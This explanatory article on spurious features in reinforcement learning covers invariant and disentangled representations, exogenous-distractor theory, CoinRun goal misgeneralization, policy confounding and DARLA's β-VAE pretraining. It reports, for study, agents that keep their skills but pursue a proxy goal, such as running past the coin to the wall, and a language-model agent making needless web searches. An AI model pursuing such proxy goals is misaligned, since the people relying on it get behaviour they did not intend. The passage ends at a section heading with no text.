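# Invariant and disentangled representations as a remedy for spurious features in reinforcement learning

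## Spurious features, invariance and disentanglement explained

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, a program that acts in an environment, learns by trial and error. The agent receives a numerical reward for its actions, and a training algorithm adjusts its behaviour to increase that reward. Researchers use the method to train robot controllers, game-playing programs and language models. A recurring problem is that agents learn to rely on spurious features. A spurious feature correlates with reward, or with good actions, during training but does not cause them, so an agent that relies on it fails when the correlation no longer holds.

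One family of remedies changes how the agent internally represents what it observes. An invariant representation leaves out whatever does not matter for the task, while a disentangled representation keeps it but stores it separately from what does matter. Both are meant to stop changes in background, lighting or colour from disrupting the agent's behaviour. The aim is also for the agent to learn this robustness from ordinary experience, without a person labelling the relevant features.

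### The vocabulary of reinforcement learning

The usual formal model is the Markov decision process (MDP). As Echchahed and Castro (2025), in *A Survey of State Representation Learning for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, set it out, the environment is at each moment in some state s, and the agent takes an action a. The environment then pays a reward R(s, a) and moves to a next state s′ with probability P(s′ | s, a). A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions. The return is the total reward from a given moment onwards, with later rewards counting for less:

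G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ is at least 0 and less than 1. Training searches for the policy with the highest expected return.

An agent with a camera receives an observation, such as an image of many thousands of pixels, and has to work out from it what matters about the state. The agent's encoder turns this observation into a short vector of numbers, the representation, and the policy acts on that vector. Many agents use an actor-critic design, in which one network (the actor) chooses actions and another (the critic) estimates their return. Much of the research on distractors uses soft actor-critic (SAC) as the standard learner. Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues (2018), in *Soft Actor-Critic*, designed it to maximise reward while keeping the choice of actions as random as possible, and it can reuse old experience.

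### Oranges in blue rooms

*DARLA* (Higgins, Pal and colleagues, 2017), a paper about an agent that learns to see before it learns to act, gives a simple example. The agent must pick up oranges and avoid apples. In training, oranges appear in blue rooms and apples in red ones. Later, oranges appear in red rooms and apples in blue ones.

Suppose each episode contains one fruit, an orange or an apple with equal probability. Picking up an orange gives a reward of +1, picking up an apple gives −1, and leaving the fruit gives 0. The rule "pick up oranges" averages 0.5 per episode, which is the best possible. The rule "pick up whatever is in a blue room" also averages 0.5 in training, because it leads to the same actions there, so more training of this kind cannot separate the two rules. After the swap, the first rule still averages 0.5, but the second picks up every apple and leaves every orange,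 for an average of −0.5, which is worse than acting at random.

A few exceptions in training help only a little. If one episode in twenty breaks the pattern, the blue-room rule still earns 0.45, only slightly less than the right rule. Higgins and colleagues add that an encoder trained on reward will probably combine fruit and room into joint categories, "orange in blue" and "apple in red", since these are arguably the most efficient summary of what is rewarded. An orange in a red room then matches nothing the policy has met.

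Spurious features also affect agents outside toy worlds and image-based tasks. In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train language-model agents on 500 factual questions, where web search is useful, and 500 mathematics problems, where a Python interpreter is useful. In one run, they put a tag resembling a web-index label before every factual question. The tag carried no information about whether a search was necessary. When they later put it before mathematics word problems from the GSM8K dataset, the agent searched the web on 40.1% of them, compared with 0.9% without the tag. Accuracy was similar with the tag (83.0%) and without it (84.4%), so a test of final answers alone would have missed this change in behaviour.

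Yang and colleagues also found that the habit formed only around the tool that the agent had learned to use well. When tags related to programming were attached to the mathematics problems, the agent made few needless Python calls on factual questions, but it had also made little progress on the mathematics. Penalizing each search or Python call that a second language model judged unnecessary removed almost all of the effect. This remedy requires a judge that can already identify unnecessary calls, and representation learning tries to do without that kind of knowledge.

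### Irrelevant features and correlated features

If the rooms also have windows with clouds drifting past, both the clouds and the room colour are nuisance factors (or distractors), because they change the image without affecting the reward or the way the task unfolds. They pose different problems for a learner. The clouds are irrelevant and carry no information about reward during or after training, but they alter many pixels and use up the encoder's capacity. Room colour is spuriously correlated with reward, which it predicts perfectly in training.

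Given enough data, a learner that discards everything unhelpful for predicting reward would therefore lose the clouds and keep the room colour. Discarding the colour requires evidence that the training correlation does not contain. Dunion, McInroe and colleagues (2023), in *Conditional Mutual Information for Disentangled Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, likewise argue that earlier methods for ignoring distractors such as background colour do nothing to keep spurious correlations out of the representation. Their example is a driving agent trained where aggressive drivers often have green cars.

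Such correlations have several origins. *Seeing is not Believing* (Ding, Shi and colleagues, 2023) traces them to an unobserved confounder, a hidden common cause of two things that do not influence each other. For example, traffic is heavy in daylight and sparse at night because the daily cycle of sun and human activity affects both brightness and traffic. A driving agent that has learned this pattern can fail when a special event fills the roads after dark. An agent's own behaviour can also create correlations. As it learns to reach a goal, its position and the goal's position coincide more often in the data.

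Watching more of the same data does not necessarily help. Liu, Cheng and Bogdan (2026), in *Discovering What You Can Control*, give a small construction in which a hidden cause C drives both the agent's action and a distractor:

action = C + noise, distractor = C + noise, next state = β × action + noise

If the first two noise terms are small and the third is large, the distractor shares more information with the action than the state does, even though the action has no effect on the distractor. A selector that ranks features by their statistical dependence on actions will therefore keep the distractor. Choosing actions at random removes the link between C and the action. The distractor then behaves as before, while the state still responds to the action.

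Liu and colleagues turned this into a procedure. They collect 80 runs under an ordinary exploratory policy and 80 under random actions, test each observed variable for a difference between the two sets, and pass only the variables that differ to SAC. On a simulated reaching task with their hardest set of distractors, SAC scored 8 with all variables, 13 with variables selected by dependence on actions, and 907 with variables selected by the randomised test. It scored 925 when given exactly the right variables. Distractors did not always hurt, however. On a walking task of medium difficulty, SAC scored 902 with all variables and 792 after selection. The test can also only detect variables that the agent influences. In the fruit example, no action turns an apple into an orange, so the test would discard the one feature on which the reward depends.

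### The exogenous block MDP

Much of the theory concerns distractors that change over time, like the clouds, rather than features like the room colour. *Provable RL with Exogenous Distractors via Multistep Inverse Dynamics* (Efroni, Misra and colleagues, 2021) introduced the theory's standard model, the exogenous block MDP (EX-BMDP). Its example is an agent walking through a park beside a pond. The agent's task depends on its position on the path, but its camera also records ducks, ripples and changing sunlight. These have their own dynamics over time, so they do not average out like sensor noise.

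In an EX-BMDP the hidden or latent state has two parts, z = (s, ξ), where s is the task part and ξ (the Greek letter xi) is the noise part. In the notation of Luo, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Behavioral Metric Learning*, the parts evolve separately and the reward depends only on the first:

p(s′, ξ′ | s, ξ, a) = p(s′ | s, a) · p(ξ′ | ξ), with reward R(s, a)

"Block" means that a latent state may produce many different observations, but no observation can come from two different latent states. Each observation therefore determines its latent state, although the agent does not know the mapping. Efroni and colleagues also require the starting distribution to factor, μ(z) = μ(s) · μ(ξ), so that task and noise begin independently.

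In *DMC-VB* (2024), a dataset for testing control of simulated robots amid visual distractors, the task part contains joint positions, velocities and the goal's location, and the noise part contains camera viewpoint, background and the robot's colour. The best action depends only on the task part.

The ideal encoder for an EX-BMDP recovers z from the observation, then drops ξ and outputs only s. Luo and colleagues call this the oracle encoder, and they say that a learned encoder achieves perfect denoising if it gives two observations the same representation exactly when the oracle does. A learned encoder can fall short by assigning different representations to the same position on the path because the ducks have moved, or by merging two positions that require different actions. The first error can leave the agent with far more states than it needs, because each position can occur with any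 arrangement of ducks. With 100 positions and 10,000 arrangements, there are a million latent states, but the task only requires telling the 100 positions apart.

The definition excludes a good deal:

- Uncontrolled quantities that matter cannot count as noise. *Is Pure Exploitation Sufficient in Exogenous MDPs with Linear Function Approximation?* (2026) studies a related model in which the exogenous part consists of things like customer demand and prices. A shop cannot control demand, but its profit depends on it, so in an EX-BMDP demand would have to belong to s.
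- The noise may not interact with the task part. A gust of wind that pushes the agent off the path is therefore not exogenous in this sense. *Guaranteed Discovery of Control-Endogenous Latent States with Multi-Step Inverse Models* (2022) notes that an earlier definition of exogenous MDPs was less strict on this point.
- Nothing relevant may be hidden from view. If a passer-by blocks the camera, one image fits several positions and the block condition fails.
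- Task and noise may not be correlated from the start, and this excludes the orange example as the agent meets it in training. An orange in a blue room has probability 0.5 there, whereas independence would make it 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25.

A guarantee proved for EX-BMDPs therefore covers drifting clouds but not room colour. Even when the environment fits the definition, correlations can appear in the data if the noise influenced the actions of whoever collected it. Theoretical work often rules this out by assumption. For example, *Why Latent Actions Fail, and How to Prevent It* (Lee, Cho and colleagues, 2026) assumes that the policy that collected the data responds only to s.

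### Discarding the nuisance or setting it apart

Given an orange in a blue room, a suitable invariant encoder outputs "orange", while a disentangled encoder outputs "fruit: orange; room: blue", with each factor in its own slot of the vector. When the room turns red, the invariant encoder's output stays the same. The disentangled encoder's room slot changes but its fruit slot does not, so the policy can still rely on a value it was trained on.

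*Representation Learning* (2012), an early review of the field, identifies "the preservation of information" as the main difference between invariant and disentangled representations. It is often hard to know in advance which features will matter, and one representation may have to serve several tasks that need different features. An encoder that discards colour, for example, would not help an agent whose next task is to find the blue room. The review therefore recommends separating as many factors as possible and discarding as little information as is practical.

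With a disentangled representation, the policy must still learn to ignore the spurious feature, and it may not. Suppose the policy scores each situation as w₁ × fruit + w₂ × room, where fruit is +1 for an orange and −1 for an apple, and room is +1 for blue and −1 for red. Suppose also that training fits this score to the reward for picking up the fruit. Fruit and room always agree in training, so any weights that add up to 1 fit perfectly. Ordinary gradient training from zero raises both weights equally and stops at ½ each. After the swap, fruit and room always disagree, so every score is zero and the agent cannot tell oranges from apples, even though its input is perfectly disentangled. If one training episode in twenty breaks the pattern, the only perfect fit puts all the weight on fruit. Even then, the error in the difference between the weights shrinks 19 times more slowly than the error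 in their sum, so a short training run may end before the policy has learned to ignore the room.

An invariant encoder avoids this trap if it has discarded the right thing. But an encoder that kept the room and discarded the fruit would fit the training data just as well, and something has to break the tie. Researchers have tried five main kinds of signal:

- Images alone can show which factors vary. *Disentangled Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, an explanatory article by researchers who work on these methods, recounts a 2019 proof by Francesco Locatello and colleagues that independently drawn images are not enough to identify the true factors. The order of successive frames adds information, though not about which factor the task needs.
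- Actions pick out what the agent can influence, subject to the problems of hidden common causes and of relevant things beyond the agent's control.
- Rewards bear directly on the task. They are also where the spurious correlation lies.
- Several training environments can expose a correlation that varies between them. If oranges are mostly in blue rooms in one building and mostly in red rooms in another, only the link between fruit and reward holds in both.
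- Hand-chosen image changes, such as recolouring the walls at random, teach the encoder to ignore whatever the designer alters. The designer has to guess correctly what will be irrelevant.

Recent work on video shows how much the missing signal matters. Lee and colleagues study models that watch recordings without action labels, infer a hidden "action" from each pair of frames, and use it to predict the second frame from the first. The second frame's background reaches the predictor only through the inferred action, so training the model to reproduce the whole frame rewards it for encoding the background in that action. They prove that a linear version of the model does this. They also tested a trained robot-video model by inferring the action from a second frame that showed a different robot body making the same movement. The prediction was much closer to that altered frame than to the true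 one. Their analysis also explains why a small number of real action labels helps: training on them pushes the inferred action to stay the same when the background differs.

### Three kinds of test

Whether a remedy works depends on what changes between training and testing. Most tests are zero-shot, meaning the agent gets no further training in the new setting. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) classifies these tests by how their conditions relate to the training conditions.

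An in-distribution test draws on the same range of conditions as training, so an agent using the blue-room rule gets a perfect score. The test still shows whether an agent can learn despite irrelevant distractors. Luo and colleagues criticize most earlier studies of one group of methods for skipping it and testing only on new backgrounds, which does not separate the ability to filter noise from the ability to handle unfamiliar noise.

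An out-of-distribution test uses nuisance values that were absent from training, such as a green room. The blue-room agent's behavior there depends on whether its encoder happens to place green nearer to blue or to red, so it may pass by luck.

In a correlation shift, such as the swapped rooms, the individual values are familiar from training but are combined differently. Kirk and colleagues use the term combinatorial interpolation when those combinations did not appear in training. In their example, training varies either friction between 0.5 and 1 with gravity fixed at 1, or gravity over the same range with friction fixed at 1, and the test sets both to 0.5. They point out that an agent cannot learn that two factors can vary independently if it has never seen them do so. A correlation shift is the most direct of the tests for spurious features, because the blue-room agent now makes the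 wrong choice every time.

Researchers often summarise such results as a generalisation gap, the difference between training and test performance. Kirk and colleagues advise against relying on the gap alone, because an agent that acts at random in both settings has a gap of zero.

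## CoinRun: an agent that pursued the wrong feature

CoinRun is a two-dimensional platform game in which a character starts at the far left of a level and has to reach a single coin, which in the standard game is always at the far right. Only the coin gives a reward, and hitting an obstacle ends the attempt. A program generates the levels from random seeds. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced the game to measure how well agents perform on new levels. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used the coin's consistent position to show that an agent can train on the correct reward and still follow the wrong feature.

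### The experiment

Langosco and colleagues trained agents on 100,000 levels for 200 million time steps using proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common actor-critic method that limits how far each update can move the policy. They then tested the agents, without further training, on levels where the coin was at a random reachable spot. This is a correlation shift because the agents had seen coins and the middle of levels during training, but never a coin in the middle of a level.

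The agents still dodged enemies and cleared obstacles, but they generally ran past the coin to the end wall. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization, in which the agent keeps its skills in a new setting but uses them to pursue a goal other than the one rewarded in training. They distinguish it from a capability failure, in which the agent dies or gets stuck, and consider it potentially more dangerous because a competent agent can do more harm than a helpless one.

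They published the failure rates as a graph. Exact figures come from a replication in *CoinRun* by Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), who scored the game somewhat differently. Their agent collected the coin in 59.13% of 50,000 levels with a moved coin. The coin often lies in the player's way, and a scripted player that chose at random between moving right, up-right and down-right collected it in 55.50% of levels. Armstrong and colleagues think the difference of 3.63 percentage points may only reflect the trained agent's skill at staying alive. In one level, the trained agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin in plain view behind it.

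When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of training levels, goal misgeneralization fell sharply. A commenter on the team's blog post, *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures* (jbkjr and Langosco, 2021), read the graph as a fall to about a third and noticed that capability failures became more frequent. On Armstrong and colleagues' figures, an agent that ignores the coin would lose less than 1% of its reward in such a training set, so a very small penalty was enough to reduce the failure. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicated the failure and found that an agent trained with coins spread over only the last 20% of the level went on to find them anywhere.

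CoinRun may be an easy case in this respect. Langosco and colleagues also trained agents in mazes where a piece of cheese always lay in the top-right corner, and these agents still went to the corner when the cheese was later placed elsewhere. When the researchers varied the cheese's position within increasingly large regions around the corner, the agents kept using location as a guide until the region was quite large.

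### Why the reward could not settle the matter

In every training level, the agent reaches the coin and the end of the level at the same time, so rewarding one also rewards the other. As with the oranges in blue rooms, more levels of this kind or a better optimiser would not separate the rule "go to the coin" from the rule "go to the end".

In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) call a level non-distinguishing if every policy optimal for the proxy goal (here, reaching the end of the level) is also optimal for the true goal. Such a level never gives a training signal against optimal pursuit of the proxy. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves a related lemma, that training in an environment ambiguous between goals may result in goal misgeneralization. The agent may also happen to learn the right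 goal, but not because of the reward.

Inductive bias, the tendency of a network and its training algorithm to find some solutions more readily than others, then breaks the tie. Langosco and colleagues expect an agent to learn a proxy when it is simpler than the true goal or leads to reward more often, and "move right" is about as simple as a policy can be. It is harder to predict which of two visual features an agent will follow. Langosco and colleagues trained a maze agent to reach a yellow line, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials, following colour over shape. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) tested 108 maze agents on 276 pairs of objects and found that shape generally guided the agents more than colour did. Both teams used PPO with convolutional networks, the usual kind for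 images, so using the same algorithm and broad type of network does not determine which feature an agent will follow.

Brown and Young also retrained most of their agents on a second object. When the second object shared a feature with the first, the agents learned to value its new feature much less than they otherwise would have. For example, an agent trained on red diamonds and then on red crosses would learn less about crosses. They trained only one agent per sequence of goals, but the pattern suggests that learning a spurious feature early can make it harder to learn a better one later.

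A better encoder does not remove the ambiguity, because a policy can receive both features intact and still rely on the wrong one, as in the earlier example of the fruit and room weights. In CoinRun, the actor and critic share an encoder. The critic's value estimates were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and a visible coin made no discernible difference to them. When Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable, the critic's estimate peaked just before the wall, but the actor continued through it in all 114 cases where it got that far. The critic had therefore learned "be at the wall" and the actor "move right", two different wrong rules that relied on the same encoder.

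In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) examined one of the maze agents, trained with cheese somewhere in the top-right 5×5 squares. About halfway through the network, 11 of 128 channels (grids of internal values) tracked the cheese wherever it was. Changing one of the 32,768 values at that layer often sent the agent to a location the researchers chose. The agent therefore represented the cheese's location and could act on it. In about 5,000 mazes where the routes to the cheese and the top-right corner diverged, the agent reached the cheese roughly 71% of the time, and its distance from the cheese helped predict whether it would.

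Langosco and jbkjr examined an existing CoinRun agent in which one internal feature appeared to detect coins on ordinary levels. On levels with moved coins, they found no feature that detected them cleanly. The failure may therefore lie partly in the encoder, although Jacob Hilton, who had worked on the original analysis of that agent, pointed out that the test levels came from a slightly different version of the game.

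Invariance is not an obvious cure either. The agent reaches the end of the level through its own actions, so the end of the level is not noise in the sense of the exogenous block MDP. An encoder that discards only what the agent cannot influence would keep it. The agent also needs to see walls to judge its jumps. Methods that compare several environments, or that work with partly correlated features, need training data in which the coin is sometimes not at the end of the level.

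### Correlations that the agent creates

The spurious correlation in CoinRun arose because the designers put the coin at the end of the level. In *Bad Habits*, Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek (2023) describe one that the agent's own behaviour produces. They call this policy confounding.

*Breaking Habits* (Suau, 2025) gives the example of an office robot that fetches coffee and makes copies. It can reach the coffee machine by a short corridor or by a longer route through the printer room. A well-trained robot takes the corridor, so it enters the printer room only when someone has asked for copies. It can therefore ignore the request once it is under way and make copies whenever it is in that room. If an obstruction later blocks the corridor, the robot goes for coffee through the printer room, makes a copy there and brings that back.

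The robot's location becomes a stand-in for the request because the request determines the route, and the route determines the location. The building itself doesn't create this correlation, since a robot that wandered at random would pass through the printer room on coffee errands too.

Suau and colleagues define the effect with the do-operator, a notation from causal inference for setting a variable by intervention rather than observing it. Let Φ(s) be the part of state s that the agent's representation keeps. A policy π confounds the representation if, for some state and action,

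R^π(Φ(s), a) ≠ R^π(do(Φ(s)), a)

or if the same mismatch holds for the next representation. The left side is the reward for action a in the states that the policy actually visits. The right side also covers states that look the same to the agent but that its policy never reaches. If the robot's representation contains only its location, making copies in the printer room always pays on the left side. On the right side it pays only when the request was for copies.

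The main experiment used a maze with two goals. A green or purple signal at the start indicates which goal gives a reward of +1; the other gives −1. The agent must remember the signal at first, but once it has settled on one path for green and another for purple, it can infer the signal from its location and no longer needs to remember it. The researchers then tested the agent with a patch of ice that pushed it from one path to the other. The PPO agents' test scores rose early in training and then fell as the agents settled on fixed paths, even though their training scores stayed high.

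Variety in the data prevented much of this. Deep Q-networks (DQN), which learn from a stored buffer of past experience, performed optimally with and without ice when the buffer held 100,000 steps. When it held 10,000 steps, nearly all from recent and similar policies, test performance declined. Replacing 20% of the PPO agent's actions with random ones also prevented the decline in this maze, but random noise was not always enough in a second environment, Key2Door.

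### How the advantage function weakens habits

*Breaking Habits* examines the advantage function, a remedy that many training algorithms already contain. Policy-gradient methods, including PPO, make a sampled action more or less likely according to a score. That score can be Q(s, a), the expected return after taking action a in state s, or the advantage, A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s), where V(s) is the average return from that state under the current policy. Practitioners usually subtract V to make the updates less noisy.

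Suau shows that the subtraction has a second effect when the representation merges several states. V is then an average over all the merged states, weighted by how often the policy visits them, and the advantage becomes

A(s, a) = (1 − p) × (Q(s, a) − Q̃)

Here p is the probability of this state-action pair among all pairs that share the representation, and Q̃ is the weighted average Q-value of the others. A very common pair has p close to 1, so its advantage shrinks towards zero, while a rare pair keeps nearly all of its weight.

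Key2Door shows the effect in numbers. The agent must fetch a key at the left end of a corridor and then open a door at the right end. Because it always starts near the key, it nearly always has the key by the time it reaches location 6, beside the door. Suppose its representation contains only the location. Suau calculated the scores for moving right from there under policies that choose the best action with different probabilities:

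| Probability of the best action | Chance of having the key | Q with key | Q without key | Advantage with key | Advantage without key |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.832 | 1 | 0 | 0.305 | −0.695 |
| 0.9 | 0.999 | 1 | 0 | 0.006 | −0.994 |

With Q-values as scores, every success pushes the policy towards "move right at location 6", while the rare failure without the key scores zero and has no effect. With advantages, successes have almost no effect once the policy reliably moves right there, while a failure pushes strongly against that move. The two scores would give the same update if averaged over unlimited samples, but the difference matters in real training, which uses small batches, many of which contain no failure.

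Suau tested this with PPO and with REINFORCE, a simpler policy-gradient method, in three small grid worlds with ten training runs each. Agents trained on advantages did well both in training and when forced off their usual paths, whereas agents trained on Q-values did poorly off their usual paths. After 100,000 steps in the two-goal maze, the Q-value agents largely ignored the signal except at the start, while the advantage agents used it throughout. The advantage agents also kept taking a variety of routes, which could account for some of their robustness. The experiments do not separate this effect from that of the rescaling.

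The PPO agents in *Bad Habits* failed even though they already used advantages. Suau suggests that this happened because most versions of PPO normalise the advantages in each batch. Normalisation undoes the rescaling, because dividing a batch of small values by their own small spread makes them large again. Consistent with this explanation, agents with normalisation failed the test in Key2Door. Larger batches helped the Q-value agents in Key2Door but made little difference in the two-goal maze.

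The theorem assumes that the agent estimates Q at least partly from the returns it obtains, and Suau draws no conclusion about complex or image-based tasks. The method also needs exceptions to amplify, and the original CoinRun training levels contain none because the coin is always at the end.

### Choosing the training levels

Langosco and colleagues added the exceptions by hand, in 2% of levels, but this requires knowing which correlation to break. Abdel Sadek and colleagues studied a way to find the right levels automatically, using regret, the difference between the best possible return on a level and the return the agent gets. An agent that always runs to the corner has no regret when the cheese is there and high regret when it is elsewhere. An adversary, a second program that searches for high-regret levels, should therefore find the ones that expose the proxy. The agent trains to minimize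 its worst-case regret, an objective known as minimax regret. Low return would be a poorer guide, because an unsolvable level also gives a low return but has zero regret.

They prove two results that show why the training objective matters. Suppose returns lie between 0 and 1, and a share α of the training levels distinguishes the intended goal from the proxy. If training stops within ε of the best average return and α is no greater than ε, a policy that fully pursues the proxy can still count as successfully trained. By contrast, a policy within ε of the minimax-regret optimum is within ε of the best return on any later mix of levels from the same space.

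In experiments on three grid-world games, they compared this approach with domain randomisation, which draws levels from a fixed mix. Domain randomisation misgeneralised until about 10% of levels were distinguishing in two of the games and until about 1% were in the third. In the cheese-in-the-corner game, every regret-based method succeeded when 1% of levels were distinguishing. The strongest method, ACCEL, stores high-regret levels and makes small random edits to them. Given exact regret values, it was robust in all three games at every non-zero share of distinguishing levels they tested, down to 0.001%.

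Exact regret is rarely available because it requires knowing the best possible return. The practical substitute for that return is the best one the agent has ever achieved on the level. With this estimate of regret, ACCEL did worse than domain randomisation in a game about collecting keys to open chests. High scores were hard to reach by chance on the distinguishing levels, so the estimate was too low for them. When the initial mix contained no distinguishing levels, ACCEL succeeded only if its edits could create some. The approach also assumes that the reward is correct on these unusual levels.

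Armstrong and colleagues tried to avoid using rewards on the new levels. Their agent explored 50 levels with moved coins, and a proprietary algorithm called ACE compared its observations with the training data and produced two candidate goals, the coin and the end of the level. A person chose between them by looking at two images, and the agent trained on the chosen goal for another 100,000 steps. It then collected the coin in 71.70% of levels, compared with 59.13% for the standard agent. A version that pursued the average of both goals, without the human choice, collected it in 65.42%.

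## DARLA: disentangled vision learned before any reward

CoinRun's agents learned to see and act at the same time, guided by reward. DARLA (DisentAngled Representation Learning Agent) learns to see first, without reward. Higgins and colleagues at DeepMind trained an encoder on unlabelled frames, with no task. They then froze the encoder and trained a policy on its output with ordinary reinforcement learning. Finally, they moved the agent to a changed environment and measured its reward zero-shot.

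An encoder trained this way was meant to store object and room separately, because nothing in its training made the combination "orange in blue" more useful to represent than the object and the room individually.

### The β-VAE

DARLA's encoder is one half of a variational autoencoder (VAE), a pair of networks that learn to compress images and restore them. For each image x, the encoder outputs a mean and a variance for each of 32 numbers, called latents. The training algorithm draws a value for every latent from the Gaussian distribution with that mean and variance. A second network, the decoder, then tries to redraw the image from the sampled vector z. The β-VAE, a variant that Higgins and others had developed shortly before, maximises

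E[log p(x | z)] − β × KL(q(z | x) ‖ p(z))

Here q(z | x) is the encoder's distribution over latents, p(x | z) is the decoder's distribution over images, and p(z) is a fixed prior under which all latents are independent Gaussians with mean 0 and variance 1. The first term rises as the redrawn image comes closer to the original. The second term is a penalty based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one distribution lies from another. For a single latent with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the divergence is

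½(μ² + σ² − ln σ² − 1)

This term is zero if the encoder outputs μ = 0 and σ = 1 for every image, but the latent is then pure noise and gives the decoder no information about the image. A latent carries information only if its mean varies from image to image by more than the noise, which makes the term positive. β is the term's weight in the loss, and at β = 1 the model is an ordinary VAE.

Averaged over all images, the penalty is the information the latents carry about the image plus the distance between the overall distribution of the latents and the prior. This distance grows when latents depend on one another. A larger β therefore pushes the encoder to use fewer latents and make them vary independently. On the robot-arm task described below, DARLA's encoder used 8 of its 32 latents, while a comparison encoder with a lower β used all 32.

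### Why objects disappeared

In first-person game frames, walls fill most of the pixels and an object only a few. Suppose that recording which of four equally common objects is present adds ln 4, or about 1.4 units, to the divergence and reduces the reconstruction error by 10 units. At β = 1, the objective improves if the encoder records the object. At β = 10, the divergence penalty is about 14 units, so the objective improves if the encoder drops the object. The encoder would still record wall colour, which might reduce the error by 1,000 units. Higgins and colleagues found that objects vanished from the reconstructed frames at the values of β they needed to separate the factors. Such an encoder is useless to an agent whose reward depends on the objects.

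Their repair was to stop comparing pixels. They first trained a denoising autoencoder, a network that receives a frame with a random rectangle blacked out and learns to restore it, in the hope that it would pick up what the scene contains. They froze this network, passed both the original frame and the β-VAE's version through it, and compared the two at one of its layers, J:

−E‖J(x̂) − J(x)‖² − β × KL(q(z | x) ‖ p(z))

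where x̂ is the redrawn frame. In this version β only sets the balance between the two terms, so its values mean little across tasks. The disentangled model for the game used β = 1 and its entangled counterpart 0.1. For the robot arm, where pixels were good enough, the values were 175 and 1.

This training used no labels, but the researchers chose β by visual inspection. They varied one latent at a time and judged from the resulting images whether each latent controlled a single recognisable factor.

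### The held-out room and the robot arm

The first test used DeepMind Lab, a three-dimensional game environment, where the agent had 60 seconds to collect objects in a room. Cans and balloons gave a reward of +1, and hats and cakes gave −1. While learning to act, the agent met balloons and cakes in both green and pink rooms, but cans and hats only in green ones. At test time, it met cans and hats in the pink room.

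This is a milder shift than the swap of oranges and apples that motivates the design. Every room held one kind of object that was rewarded and one that was punished, so room colour never predicted reward. Balloons and cakes also kept their values in both rooms, which gave the policy evidence that it could ignore the room. The test shows whether an agent still recognises a can against an unfamiliar wall, but not whether it would ignore a room colour that had predicted reward perfectly.

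The second experiment used Jaco, a robot arm that had to reach for an object. Training took place in a simulator, where the table and object colours changed every episode and the camera position varied slightly. The simulation-to-simulation test was out-of-distribution because it used new object colours and camera positions that overlapped little with the training range. In the simulation-to-reality test, the same policy controlled the physical arm, and the camera images contained shadows and reflections that the simulator lacked.

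In the game, Higgins and colleagues combined the encoder with three learning algorithms: DQN, described earlier; A3C, an actor-critic method in which several copies of the agent act in parallel and update shared networks; and episodic control, which looks up similar past situations and repeats the action that earned most. The arm used A3C. These are the average rewards per episode in the changed environments:

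| Encoder | Game, DQN | Game, A3C | Game, episodic control | Arm, new simulation | Arm, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard agent, no pretraining | 1.86 | 5.32 | −0.41 | 97.64 | 94.56 |
| Denoising autoencoder, frozen | 7.83 | 6.74 | 5.59 | 85.15 | 100.72 |
| Entangled β-VAE, frozen | 3.45 | 15.66 | 5.69 | 84.77 | 59.99 |
| DARLA, frozen | 10.25 | 19.70 | 11.41 | 100.85 | 108.20 |
| DARLA, fine-tuned on reward | 13.36 | 1.40 | – | 86.59 | 99.25 |

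Higgins and colleagues report a median improvement of 270.3% over the standard agent, or "2.7 times". That figure matches the A3C column, where DARLA's score is 3.7 times the standard agent's, an increase of about 270%. The gains varied widely, and on the arm they were about 3% in the new simulation and 14% in reality.

The entangled encoder is a fairer comparison than the standard agent because it learned from the same pretraining frames as DARLA, while the standard agent had none of them. DARLA beat the entangled encoder in every column, by a modest margin with A3C in the game and a very large one on the real arm. The denoising autoencoder also beat the standard agent on the real arm, with no pressure to disentangle, which suggests that some of the benefit came from pretraining or from freezing the encoder.

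To test disentanglement more directly, the researchers trained encoders with different values of β and compared the game scores of episodic control agents that used them. Disentanglement and transfer had a correlation of 0.6, so one explains about 36% of the variance in the other. But the measure of disentanglement was also a small transfer test. The researchers trained a linear classifier to name the room and the object from the encoder's output on some pairings, then scored it on the others. An encoder that passes this test already does much of what the game requires. A later experiment with a robot finger, covered in the next section, examined the link between disentanglement and transfer with many more encoders.

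Fine-tuning the encoder on reward while the policy learned had opposite effects on the two algorithms. With A3C, the game score fell from 19.7 to 1.4, below the standard agent's, and scores fell in both arm tests too. Starting with a good encoder did not prevent overfitting to the training rooms. With DQN, the game score rose from 10.25 to 13.36. Higgins and colleagues did not explain this difference. DQN's store of old experience, which protected agents from habits in the two-goal maze, may have helped here too.

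Freezing the encoder also lowered final scores in the training rooms, by around 20% compared with agents whose encoders could adapt to the task.

### What the pretraining frames contained

The game result depends on a condition given in a footnote to the DARLA paper, that the researchers showed the encoder every pairing of a room with an individual object type during pretraining. Its training images included pink rooms with cans and pink rooms with hats, which the policy did not encounter until the test. Similarly, because a fully trained arm is usually near its target, they had the arm reach for invisible objects at random positions while the visible object lay elsewhere. In the 4 million frames they collected, the arm's position was therefore unrelated to the object's.

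The encoder's training data therefore lacked the correlation present in the policy's training data. With that correlation, the β-VAE objective would favour the wrong representation. Suppose every pretraining frame showed either an orange in a blue room or an apple in a red one, equally often. A single latent that distinguishes the two scenes would let the decoder reconstruct both the fruit and the room, and would add at least ln 2 (about 0.7 nats) to the KL divergence. Separate latents for the fruit and the room would each add at least that much without improving the reconstruction. A higher β increases the single latent's advantage.

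DARLA thus moves the problem of spurious correlations from the policy's training data to the encoder's. This helps when unlabelled frames with uncorrelated factors are easy to collect, as in a simulator whose designer can place any object in any room. The designer must still know which factors to vary independently, and an agent that learns only from its own correlated experience has no such frames.

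### Why images alone cannot reveal the factors

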